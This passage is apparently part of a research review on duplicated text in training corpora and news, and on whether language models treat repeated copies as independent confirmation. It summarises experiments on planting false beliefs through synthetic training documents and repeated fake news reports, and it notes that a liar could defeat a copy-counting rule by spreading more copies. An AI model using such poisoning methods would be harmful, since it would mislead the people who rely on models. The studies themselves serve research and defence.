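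Building a suffix array of a very large corpus takes a lot of computing resources, so developers usually split the corpus into parts here too. Olmo 3's developers used 57 parts and searched each one for repeats of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words. This removed 14% of the text left after MinHash. If documents were assigned to parts at random, both copies of a passage that occurs twice would be in the same part less than 2% of the time. A menu that occurs a million times would appear in every part, so this method removes common boilerplate much more thoroughly than an article that one other site has reposted.

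Wang and colleagues avoided the split by counting across the whole corpus. They cut documents at paragraph, line and sentence boundaries, hashed each piece, and added up the counts. This gives the true number of occurrences of each piece, but misses repeated passages that start or end in the middle of one. How many copies to keep is a separate decision, and it partly determines whether removing copies makes a better model.

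### Copying between news outlets

Copying is most likely to look like agreement in news. Ten newspapers that print the same report seem to be ten sources, even if one agency wrote it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured this in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, as part of a study of whether AI judges treat copies as independent evidence.

The researchers drew 200,000 English articles at random from CC-News, Common Crawl's collection of news pages. The articles dated from 2017 to 2019 and came from 6,877 outlets. The researchers compared the first 2,000 characters of each article using five-word shingles and 64 hash functions, and counted two articles as near-copies if their estimated similarity was at least 0.6. They found a near-copy at another outlet for 37,705 articles, or 18.9%.

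These articles formed 12,243 clusters. Most clusters (7,550) covered only two outlets, 3,858 covered three to five, 670 covered six to ten, and 165 covered more than ten. Keeping one article from each cluster would remove 25,462 articles, about 13% of the sample.

The 18.9% is a lower bound because the sample contains only about 28% of the collection. If an article in the sample has one copy elsewhere in the collection, there is a 28% chance that the sample also contains that copy. With three copies, the chance of finding at least one is 63%, and with ten it is 96%. The count therefore includes almost all the stories that many outlets reprinted, but misses most of those that only one other outlet reprinted.

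The result depends little on the settings. It stayed between 18.5% and 19.4% whether the comparison used the first 1,000 characters, the full article, or a length in between, and it fell from 19.9% to 17.4% as the similarity threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.7. Because articles can be linked through other articles, a cluster could contain unrelated stories, but 98% of the articles in clusters of three or more were direct near-copies of the earliest article in their cluster.

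To find out why the articles matched, the researchers labelled 150 of the detected pairs:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both carry the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets have the same owner | 40 |
| Syndication (licensed material from a source other than an agency) | 22 |
| Both reproduce the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

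Shared ownership and syndication together account for more pairs of copied news articles than agency stories, the best-known kind of news copying. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts. They agreed in every case on whether one article depended on the other or on a common source, and they agreed on the exact label in 84 cases.

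All 27 false matches came from boilerplate, such as login pages, paywall notices and standard templates for reports. If a page is mostly a subscription notice, the detector compares the notices instead of the articles. The researchers then deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles and ran the detector again. It still found 116 of the 123 real matches but only 3 of the 27 false ones.

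Surprisingly, the overall share of articles with a near-copy stayed at 18.9%. One possible reason is that deleting each outlet's own boilerplate also revealed real copies that the boilerplate had hidden. Another is that a few widely used notices can produce many pairs from relatively few articles, so false matches may be more common among pairs than among articles.

### Copies in new words

Outlets often edit an agency story before printing it. Metales and colleagues imitated this with 200 articles by removing the dateline and the agency's credit, dropping the first line and cutting the last 30%. The detector still linked 92% of these edited reprints to their originals. The researchers then prompted phi4, a small language model, to rewrite the same articles as a different newspaper would, while keeping every fact, name and number. The detector found none of these 200 rewrites, nor any of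 the 200 by Llama 3.2 or the 200 by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The reason is that a five-word shingle stays intact only if none of its words change. Suppose a writer replaces each word with probability 0.1, without changing the length or order of the text. Each shingle then stays intact with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the similarity of the two versions is about 0.59 / (2 − 0.59) = 0.42. This is below the threshold of 0.6, and FineWeb2's setting would match such a pair only about 1% of the time. The AI rewrites changed far more than one word in ten, and the median similarity of phi4's versions to the originals was 0.04.

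The CC-News articles are older than ChatGPT, so few of them can be AI rewrites. In a newer corpus, a low duplicate rate could mean that outlets do more of their own reporting or that they use software to reword the same reports. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because a third or more of new English-language websites contain AI-written text.

Metales and colleagues tried to detect rewrites by their content. An independent report of an event usually includes names, dates or figures that an earlier report lacks, whereas a rewrite mostly repeats them. If $E(o)$ is the set of such items and quotations in the earlier report and $E(r)$ is the set in the later one, the novelty of the later report is

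$$N = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

The novelty of the later report is the share of its items that do not appear in the earlier one. If the later report has 12 items and 4 are new, its novelty is 0.33. This is below the cut-off of 0.4, so the test classifies the report as a copy.

The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini's and 81% of Llama's, and it wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But the models had instructions to keep every name and number, which made their rewrites easier to catch. When phi4 also invented a few details, the test caught 74% of its rewrites.

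It did much worse on articles that journalists had written from a shared source, such as a press release or an agency story. It recognised 11 of 63 such pairs, or 17%. Reporters usually add names and figures, so the median novelty of these articles was 0.57, not far below the 0.68 of independent reports. Simple shingle matching separated the two groups better than any other method the researchers tried, because some journalists keep long passages of the original.

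This kind of dependence may be very common. Metales and colleagues cite an older study of British national newspapers by Lewis and others, in which most articles relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. Current methods would count many such articles as separate sources, even when they repeat a claim from one press office.

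## Does a language model mistake repetition for wider support?

When ten newspapers print one press office's claim, a careful reader counts one source. People are bad at this even when they know that every statement comes from the same person. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) showed 177 students comments from an invented focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Some students read three supportive comments by three different people, some read the same three comments attributed to one man, Jim, and some read only one comment by Jim. All the students then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners supported the idea.

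The average estimates were 72% when three people gave the opinion, 66% when Jim gave it three times, and 57% when Jim gave it once. Hearing from Jim two more times therefore raised the estimate about 60% as much as hearing from two more people. The pattern held among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people they had read, so confusion about who spoke doesn't explain it. Weaver and colleagues attribute it to familiarity. An opinion feels common to people who have met it several times, and they can tell little from that feeling about where they met it.

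A repeated claim can appear in a language model's training data or in its prompt, the text it receives along with a question. Repetition in training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while repetition in a prompt only adds to the model's input. The evidence on prompts is much better because experimenting with prompts is far cheaper than training a model.

### Political text in open corpora

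Training loss is computed over tokens, not people, so we should expect a model's opinions to follow each opinion's share of the text in its corpus. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared three open models with their training data. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia because the models' training data do not overlap. They drew random samples of roughly 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset and used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

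| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

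Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to answer requests. Its data contain less political text than the pretraining corpora, but their political text is more one-sided.

The exact ratios are uncertain. On a test set of news articles, the labelling method missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones, which would make the true ratios higher. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. Since about 94% of the documents in the pretraining samples count as neutral, even a much lower error rate on those documents would add many false labels to both sides. The direction of the tilt is more certain, because a separate count based on the known leanings of news websites showed the same tilt in the three corpora that record web addresses.

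Ceron and colleagues measured the models' own stances using 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that match voters with parties. Each statement belonged to one or more of eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. The researchers wrote six versions of each statement, including a negated one, and combined each version with each of 12 instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on an issue runs from −1 if it always opposes the policy to 1 if it always supports it.

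For the training data, another language model labelled documents as supporting or opposing each policy. With $S$ supporting documents and $O$ opposing ones, the dataset's stance is

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

so 60 documents in favour and 40 against give a stance of 0.2.

Each comparison of a model with a dataset consists of eight pairs of numbers, one pair for each issue. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven comparisons. For Olmo 3, it was 0.92 before post-training and 0.96 afterwards. For Falcon2, it was 0.88. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant because the model gave many invalid answers.

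This is weaker evidence than the correlation of 0.88 suggests. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98 because the comparison covers eight issues. Five of the seven comparisons also involve versions of one model, Olmo 3. And a correlation doesn't measure whether a model's stances are as strong as its corpus's. It would be 1 even if the model's stance on every issue were exactly twice as strong.

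A bigger problem is that the pretraining corpora resemble one another. Their stances have an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon2 would probably match Olmo 3's training data almost as well as its own. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model learned its opinions from its particular corpus or whether its opinions and corpus both reflect the English-language web in general. Ceron and colleagues describe the result as an association, which does not establish that changing the data would change the model.

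The study also counts documents rather than authors, so it can't show whether models follow a view's share of the text or its share of the writers. Testing that would require first identifying the authors, then finding issues on which the two shares differ.

### Training on a rising share of false claims

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) reports an experiment, which can show cause and effect where a correlation can't. The researchers continued the pretraining of four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-known facts. Some statements were correct and others plausible but wrong, such as that the fastest animal is the tiger. They varied the proportion of false statements and then questioned the models.

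Typically, 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version. The last column below is a rough estimate that excludes these answers, assuming they made up 30% of answers throughout.

| False share of the training statements | False share of all answers | False share of clear answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The models' clear answers roughly matched the proportions in the text, even though models of this kind have already learned most of these facts before this training. This is close to what we would expect from the training loss, which is lowest when a model gives each answer as often as it appears in the text. At the highest proportions, the answers fell somewhat short of the text's share, so the models seem to have retained some of what they learned earlier.

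The conditions were extreme because the training text contained only these statements. Any one claim is a tiny fraction of a web corpus, although its share of the text on its own topic may matter more. Churina and colleagues also wrote each claim in the styles of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic papers, so the false claims looked like the work of many writers. They did not compare this with a single voice making the same claim equally often.

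In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether the truth has any advantage when correct and wrong versions are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then divided the probability a model gave to the correct solution by the total it gave to that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model that only reproduced the frequencies would score 50%.

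When the errors were random, his model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the larger model scored 49%, so it had no preference either. A further test did find a preference for the truth over a false rule that spoiled only the first step of a calculation, so making errors consistent doesn't always remove that preference. Independent mistakes by many people tend to vary, whereas a prolific author who repeats the same mistake produces consistent errors. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and findings about wrong answers to maths problems may not apply to political opinions.

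Metales and colleagues came closest to varying only the number of copies. They updated a small Qwen model on a simulated stream of news in which each lie appeared in one original report and ten copies. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every report, and 83% when it trained on each claim only the first time it appeared. This difference could be due to chance.

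At face value, ten extra copies made almost no difference. But the training procedure took eight steps on each small batch of reports and kept replaying claims from earlier batches, so the model trained repeatedly even on a claim it had accepted only once. The lies were also about people the model had never encountered, so it had no earlier knowledge that contradicted them.

### Two names or two copies?

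Many AI systems search for documents and place them in the prompt before the model answers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models choose between documents that contradict each other. A typical prompt contained two tables about an invented person that differed in one detail, such as nationality, and the model had to pick one of the two answers. Each model first answered without any sources, then with a source named above each table. The change in the probability of answer A measures the model's preference for the source that supports A:

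$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

The models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. The researchers then tried to overturn this ranking by strengthening the social media side against a government source. They did so in three ways and measured how far each one shifted the models' preference:

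| Support for the social media answer | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer in the first two cases and kept to the government's in the third. A model that counted people would treat the first and third cases alike, since each has two users, and would largely ignore the repetition in the second. Instead, one user's repetition had 89% of the effect of a second user with a second copy. The corresponding figure for Jim among Weaver's students was about 60%, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

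The third case may understate the effect of a second person, because a name in a heading is a small part of a prompt and easy to overlook. The models also had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step. When Schuster and colleagues told them to assess the sources' credibility and not to be influenced by simple repetition, the effect of repetition shrank, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

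Further training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, so that when a table appeared twice, it gave the same probabilities as the original model gave when the table appeared once. They combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility. When a government source conflicted with repeated text that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The test used source types that were absent from the extra training, but the same kind of invented tables, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat ordinary documents.

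### Copies as confirmation

Metales and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to accept a claim when it sees more copies of the same report. They showed four models invented news reports and asked whether the claim in them was true or false. The table gives the share of 80 lies about invented people that each model accepted. Except where noted, each copy carried a different outlet's name.

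| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three copies, all from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three copies | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Five copies | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Ten copies | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Three reports in different words | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
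| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the lies. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies. The reports were their only evidence, so believing one was not necessarily an error. But identical reprints should not have raised acceptance, because they contained no new information. They raised it from 6% to 71% in Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% in phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted claims after a single report, so its rate had little room to rise, and the rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant.

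The first three rows resemble Weaver's experiment, with news outlets in place of people. Llama 3.2 responded only to the number of outlets. phi4 also responded to repetition by one outlet, which accounted for about 60% of its total rise, as it did for the students. But the three outlets carried identical text, so neither model was responding to independent reporting.

Llama 3.2's result is hard to reconcile with those of Schuster and colleagues, because their 13 models included the same 3-billion-parameter version, and it too favoured one user's repeated table. The difference may lie in the task, since their model chose between two conflicting answers, while here it judged a single claim that nothing contradicted. Whether a model responds to the number of copies or the number of names seems to depend on the details of the prompt as well as on the model.

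More copies did not always make a claim more convincing. Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three. Metales and colleagues tested whether prompt length was responsible by mixing three copies with seven unrelated reports. phi4 still accepted 0.93 of the lies, so length doesn't explain its drop. Llama 3.2 accepted only 0.40, so length may explain its drop. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts broke off before reaching a verdict. Excluding those raises its acceptance rate for ten copies from 0.50 to 0.61, still far below 0.90.

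Another possibility is that so much identical text looks suspicious. When the three copies carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, which would not normally publish identical reports, phi4's acceptance fell from 0.90 to 0.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.50. Either way, doubling the number of copies may not double the effect.

What a model already knows also limits the effect. For lies that contradicted facts the models were likely to know, three copies raised acceptance only from 0.07 to 0.24 in phi4 and from 0.06 to 0.16 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acceptance rose by similar amounts for genuine updates to such facts, which a model should accept.

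### Telling a model where reports come from

The last row of the table shows the effect of an obvious remedy, adding a note that all the reports are reprints of one agency story. The note had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more cautious, especially with ten copies, where its acceptance fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the lies altogether.

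Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, but a model that understood the note would have treated three reprints as one report and accepted 64% of the claims. Gemini also rejected all the true claims about invented people, and when "unsure" was an available answer, it chose that every time. It seems to have read the note as a warning about the reports rather than as information about the number of sources.

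A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any of the models, while a note that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 1.00 to 0.36. Such notes are a fairly safe defence against lies, but they can make a model reject real news that reached the public through one news agency.

The alternative is to remove the copies before the model sees them. In their simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues had each of the four models decide which claims another model should learn. The judge saw either all the reports of a claim or only the earliest report from each duplicate cluster. Showing one report per cluster reduced the share of copied lies that the judges accepted:

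| Judge | All reports | One report per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| phi4 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Removing copies reduced the share of true claims accepted only slightly, by at most 4.2 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least, because removing copies can't help a model that already accepts a claim after one report.

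Counting clusters without a judge worked badly. Suppose a system accepts any claim that appears in at least two clusters. Like the real detector, the simulated one links 92% of lightly edited copies, and every copy that it misses looks like a new source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{10} = 0.57$$

and the rule did accept 57% of the copied lies. It also rejected half of the true claims, because only one source had reported them. Someone spreading a lie could beat this rule simply by sending out more copies.

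The text detector missed all the reworded copies, so showing one report per cluster had no effect on them. Metales and colleagues ran a second test on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims, and added their check for new names and figures. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from between 0.57 and 0.67 to 0.09 for plain copies, 0.14 for rewrites, and 0.34 for rewrites with invented details. No method caught two outlets that agreed on a lie in advance without copying each other's text.

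### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Models respond to the support for a claim when the prompt states that support outright. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a false claim in a prompt sways models far more often when it comes from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or several independent sources that agree, than when it is only the user's own belief.

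Language models don't trust sources in proportion to their reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, a 2026 study of hint-following, two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading which answer a predictor had chosen and how accurate the predictor was. They moved toward the predictor's answer even when the prompt described it as 25% accurate, which is no better than guessing among four options, or as 0% accurate, which should rule that answer out. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy, found that no model consistently trusted the reliable source when two sources conflicted. Llama models tended to favour whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last.

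Better evidence that models can weigh sources comes from a training experiment. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described every chatbot but disagreed about what it did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source that matched one of the two accounts. They then asked the model about the other 20, for which it had only the two conflicting accounts.

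When TechNews had been right about all 40 chatbots, the model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the other 20. When TechNews had been right three-quarters of the time, the model still did so for 92%. The model gave TechNews more weight than its volume of text would justify, since both sources had supplied the same number of descriptions and a model that only reproduced frequencies would have split evenly between them.

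Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found something similar by training Pythia in two stages. The first stage included statements that assigned made-up names to famous people. A random string of letters marked the statements that agreed with the other training data, and a different string marked those that did not. In the second stage, the model learned new statements more fully if they carried the first string, although nothing in that stage indicated which ones were true.

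The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones, which suggests that current models might do this more. In one test, however, statements with a string the model had never seen did even better than those with the reliable string. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, though it disappeared when they combined the two stages.

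A later experiment on a much larger model found no such effect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents that supported a single false claim, for example that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F. They attributed the information to well-known people and institutions in one version, to invented ones in another, and to nobody in a third. All three versions were equally effective at getting the model to treat the claim as true.

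These findings may be compatible. In the two earlier experiments, some sources agreed with the rest of the training data better than others, so learning to tell them apart helped the model predict that data. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed with one another, so they contained no conflicts or differences in reliability for the model to learn from.

Learned reliability may not correct for prolific authors. In those experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the other training text. If a few people wrote most of the text on a subject, they and anyone who agreed with them would look reliable, and the model might give their view even more weight than its share of the text.

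For any of this to happen in pretraining, a model needs information about which documents share a source, but many corpora contain only the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes supplying this information by placing each document's web address before its text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average performance of standard pretraining with 33% less data. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This method groups documents by website rather than by author, but developers could use authors' names in the same way where they have them.

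### Many authors or one?

No published experiment seems to have isolated the comparison that matters most for web corpora, which is between many authors and one prolific author when the total amount of pretraining text is the same. The closest experiments vary the wording and do not examine authorship.

Berglund and colleagues found that varying the wording can make a large difference. When they trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, it followed the description at most 6% of the time, barely above the 2% before training. It did so 17% of the time when trained on 300 paraphrases instead. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions were used to generate them. More variety barely changed the model's answers to direct questions about the false claim, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim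 in other contexts, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

In another comparison, a model saw either 40,000 different documents or 2,000 documents 20 times each. The smaller set was about as effective at making the model believe plausible claims. For one far-fetched claim, the model's belief was 80% with the larger set and 50% with the smaller one.

In each of these experiments, however, language models wrote all the varied text, so it is more like the work of one prolific writer with a large vocabulary than the work of a crowd. The results suggest that such a writer could influence a model more than verbatim copies would. The writer might also influence it as much as many separate people would, but the experiments didn't test this.

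Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on identical posts, with a different author's name before each post in one corpus and the same name before every post in the other. A second pair of corpora, equal in length, could compare posts by many real people with posts by one person, which would include differences in style and opinion that changing the names does not capture. Researchers could then prompt each model for a view on the subject and, separately, for the share of people who agree with it. A model might learn that one person wrote everything and correctly report that the view has little support, but still express that view when prompts do not mention its source.

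## Should copies be deleted, kept or counted?

Developers currently delete all but one document from each cluster of duplicates, keep all the copies, or delete the extra copies but use the number of copies to set the weight of the remaining document. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deletion across all sources at once. When two documents match, the developers remove the one that ranks lower for source and quality, accepting that they will sometimes remove a text that was not a copy.

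Developers usually decide whether to delete, keep or count copies by training models on different versions of a corpus and comparing the models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A choice that raises those scores can still make the corpus a less accurate guide to public opinion.

### What repeated text costs a model

The best-known argument for deletion is that models memorise text that recurs often in their training data. Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. After one pass through its training data, each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. Passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data word for word made up 1.9% of the first model's output, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for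 the other two. When the researchers gave the first model the opening 32 tokens of a training text that had duplicates, it reproduced the continuation almost exactly in more than 40% of cases.

Copies also make tests less reliable. About 14% of the RealNews articles set aside for testing had a near-duplicate among the training articles, so a model could do well on them by memorising their near-duplicates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that deduplication reduces memorisation, but noted that no method finds every copy.

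Memorising some texts word for word would matter less if the model learned everything else equally well. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters, taking 90% of the tokens from documents that appeared once and 10% from a smaller pool of documents that each appeared $R$ times. For $T$ training tokens, the pool contains $0.1T/R$ distinct tokens, so raising $R$ shrinks the pool without changing the total amount of repeated text.

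The models did worst on new text when the repeated data appeared a moderate number of times. For the largest model, performance was worst with a pool of about 4.5 million tokens that appeared about 155 times in training. A much smaller pool takes up little of a model's capacity even if the model memorises all of it, and a much larger pool, repeated only a few times, is almost as useful as fresh text. Harm peaks in between, where the pool is large enough to occupy much of the model's capacity and repeated often enough for the model to memorise it. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) had reported a similar peak, but measured the damage as a loss of effective model size.

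Chudnovsky and colleagues instead expressed it as wasted computation. From their models without repeats, they fitted a formula for the loss on new text after $C$ arithmetic operations:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^5 \, C^{-0.317}$$

For the largest model, this gives a loss of about 2.93 with the full computation and 3.00 with 67% of it. The worst repeats raised the loss by the same amount, so an increase of less than 3% was equivalent to removing a third of the computation. If the model had merely learned nothing from the repeated tokens, one would expect the effect to match a cut of about a tenth, so the copies seem to have harmed the model as well as wasting computation.

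The worst number of repeats also fell as models grew, from about 1,400 for the smallest to 155 for the largest. Extending the trend to a model with 7 billion parameters gives about 8. That is a long extrapolation, to a model 20 times larger than any in the experiment, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that the formula can't be exactly right for very large models.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found a related pattern when a model is trained repeatedly on its entire training set. The harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models and smaller collections. But the model still learns from repeated text, so the harm does not immediately outweigh the benefit. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work by Muennighoff and others in which about four passes through a whole corpus were nearly as good as the same amount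 of fresh text.

### Copies in meaning

Software that matches words can't find a translation or a thorough rewrite. These may still act as copies during training, and more so in better models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered versions of each by swapping characters, dropping words, changing the capitalisation, or translating the page into Chinese, French or German. For a range of models, they calculated the gradient of each version, the direction in which training on that text would push the model's parameters.

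In weak models, several of these changes left the gradients of a page and its altered version no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages. These gradients depended mainly on the text's language and capital letters. As models became more capable, the gradients of the two versions pointed in increasingly similar directions.

Kazdan and colleagues also worked out how much distinct information a corpus would provide to such a model. Suppose it contains $n$ documents, and let $w_z$ be the share of them with meaning $z$. The effective number of meanings is $K = 1/\sum_z w_z^2$, which is the formula for the effective number of authors with meanings in place of people. If $\rho$ is the degree to which the gradients of two texts with the same meaning agree, from 0 to 1, the corpus is worth about

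$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent documents. With 10 million documents and a million meanings, a model with $\rho = 0.1$ gets the equivalent of 5 million independent documents, while a better model with $\rho = 0.5$ gets only about 1.7 million from the same corpus.

Large corpora also contain more of these near-repeats than small samples suggest. Kazdan and colleagues converted about 190 million pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. The distance shrank at a steady, predictable rate as samples grew to about a million pages, but much faster beyond 10 million. In a collection of machine-written text, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that size.

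The evidence for harm is less direct. The altered versions were translations or had small surface changes, so the experiment did not test free paraphrase. The models the researchers could train were too small to detect shared meaning, so their own training runs used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they describe as a worst case.

Deleting texts that duplicate each other's meaning would be a mistake for anyone who wants to count people, even if such duplicates do slow learning. A hundred townspeople might each write that the council should build a bridge, or one person might rewrite the same post a hundred times. Either way, the result is a hundred texts with much the same meaning, and a filter for meaning would reduce each set to a single text. A capable model doesn't discount the repeats on its own, either. When two texts push its parameters in the same direction, their effects add up,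 so each new version of a reworded claim can still increase the claim's influence.

### When deleting copies made models worse

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) report that they expected removing duplicates from all 96 of their crawls together to improve their models. They started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, removing from each older crawl any page that matched one they had already kept. This cut the corpus from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on the smaller corpus scored only slightly better than one trained on the version with duplicates, and far below one trained on the RefinedWeb corpus.

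To find out why, they examined a 2013 crawl, of which only about 10% was left. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens they had kept and another on text they had discarded, after removing duplicates within that crawl alone. The discarded text produced the better model. In the samples they read, the kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

The order in which the crawls were deduplicated probably explains much of this. If a useful page stayed online from 2013 to 2023, the procedure kept it in a recent crawl and removed it from the 2013 one. The pages left in the 2013 crawl were largely ones that had since changed or disappeared. A model trained on the full deduplicated corpus gets one copy of every page, however long it stayed online, so short-lived pages make up a much larger share of the text than they did before.

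The developers then removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. This left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's scores. Penedo and colleagues suspect that deduplication helps mostly by removing copies from clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing them from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried several gentler ways of removing duplicates across crawls, but none did better than deduplicating each crawl separately.

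This result doesn't hold for every part of the corpus. *Primus* (2025) selected pages about cybersecurity from FineWeb and found that most were copies. Removing duplicates from the highest-scoring pages cut 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. The paper then trained an 8-billion-parameter model for two passes on either this deduplicated text or an equally large random sample with the duplicates left in. The model trained on deduplicated text scored significantly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. A filter had already selected these pages for relevance, so the number of copies may have been a less useful signal. The sample with duplicates also contained less distinct text.

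### Turning the number of copies into a weight

FineWeb's method leaves a page in the corpus once for every crawl that saved it, up to 96 times. For FineWeb2, the developers instead removed duplicates across all crawls, recorded how many copies each document had, and used that count to decide how often to repeat the copy they kept. They call this step rehydration.

To measure text quality at each cluster size, Penedo and colleagues used filters they had already built. These filters remove documents with signs of poor text, such as too many repeated words or too few of a language's common words. They calculated the share of documents that the filters removed overall and for each cluster size. In most languages they checked, the removal rate was high for pages that nobody had copied, lower for pages with a moderate number of copies, and high again for the most-copied pages.

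The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, so its documents appear ten times in training. Every size with a removal rate above the overall rate gets a weight of 1. The others fall in between. If $r$ is the removal rate for a cluster size, $r_{\min}$ the lowest rate and $r_{\text{all}}$ the overall rate, a straight-line version of the rule is

$$w = 1 + 9 \times \frac{r_{\text{all}} - r}{r_{\text{all}} - r_{\min}}$$

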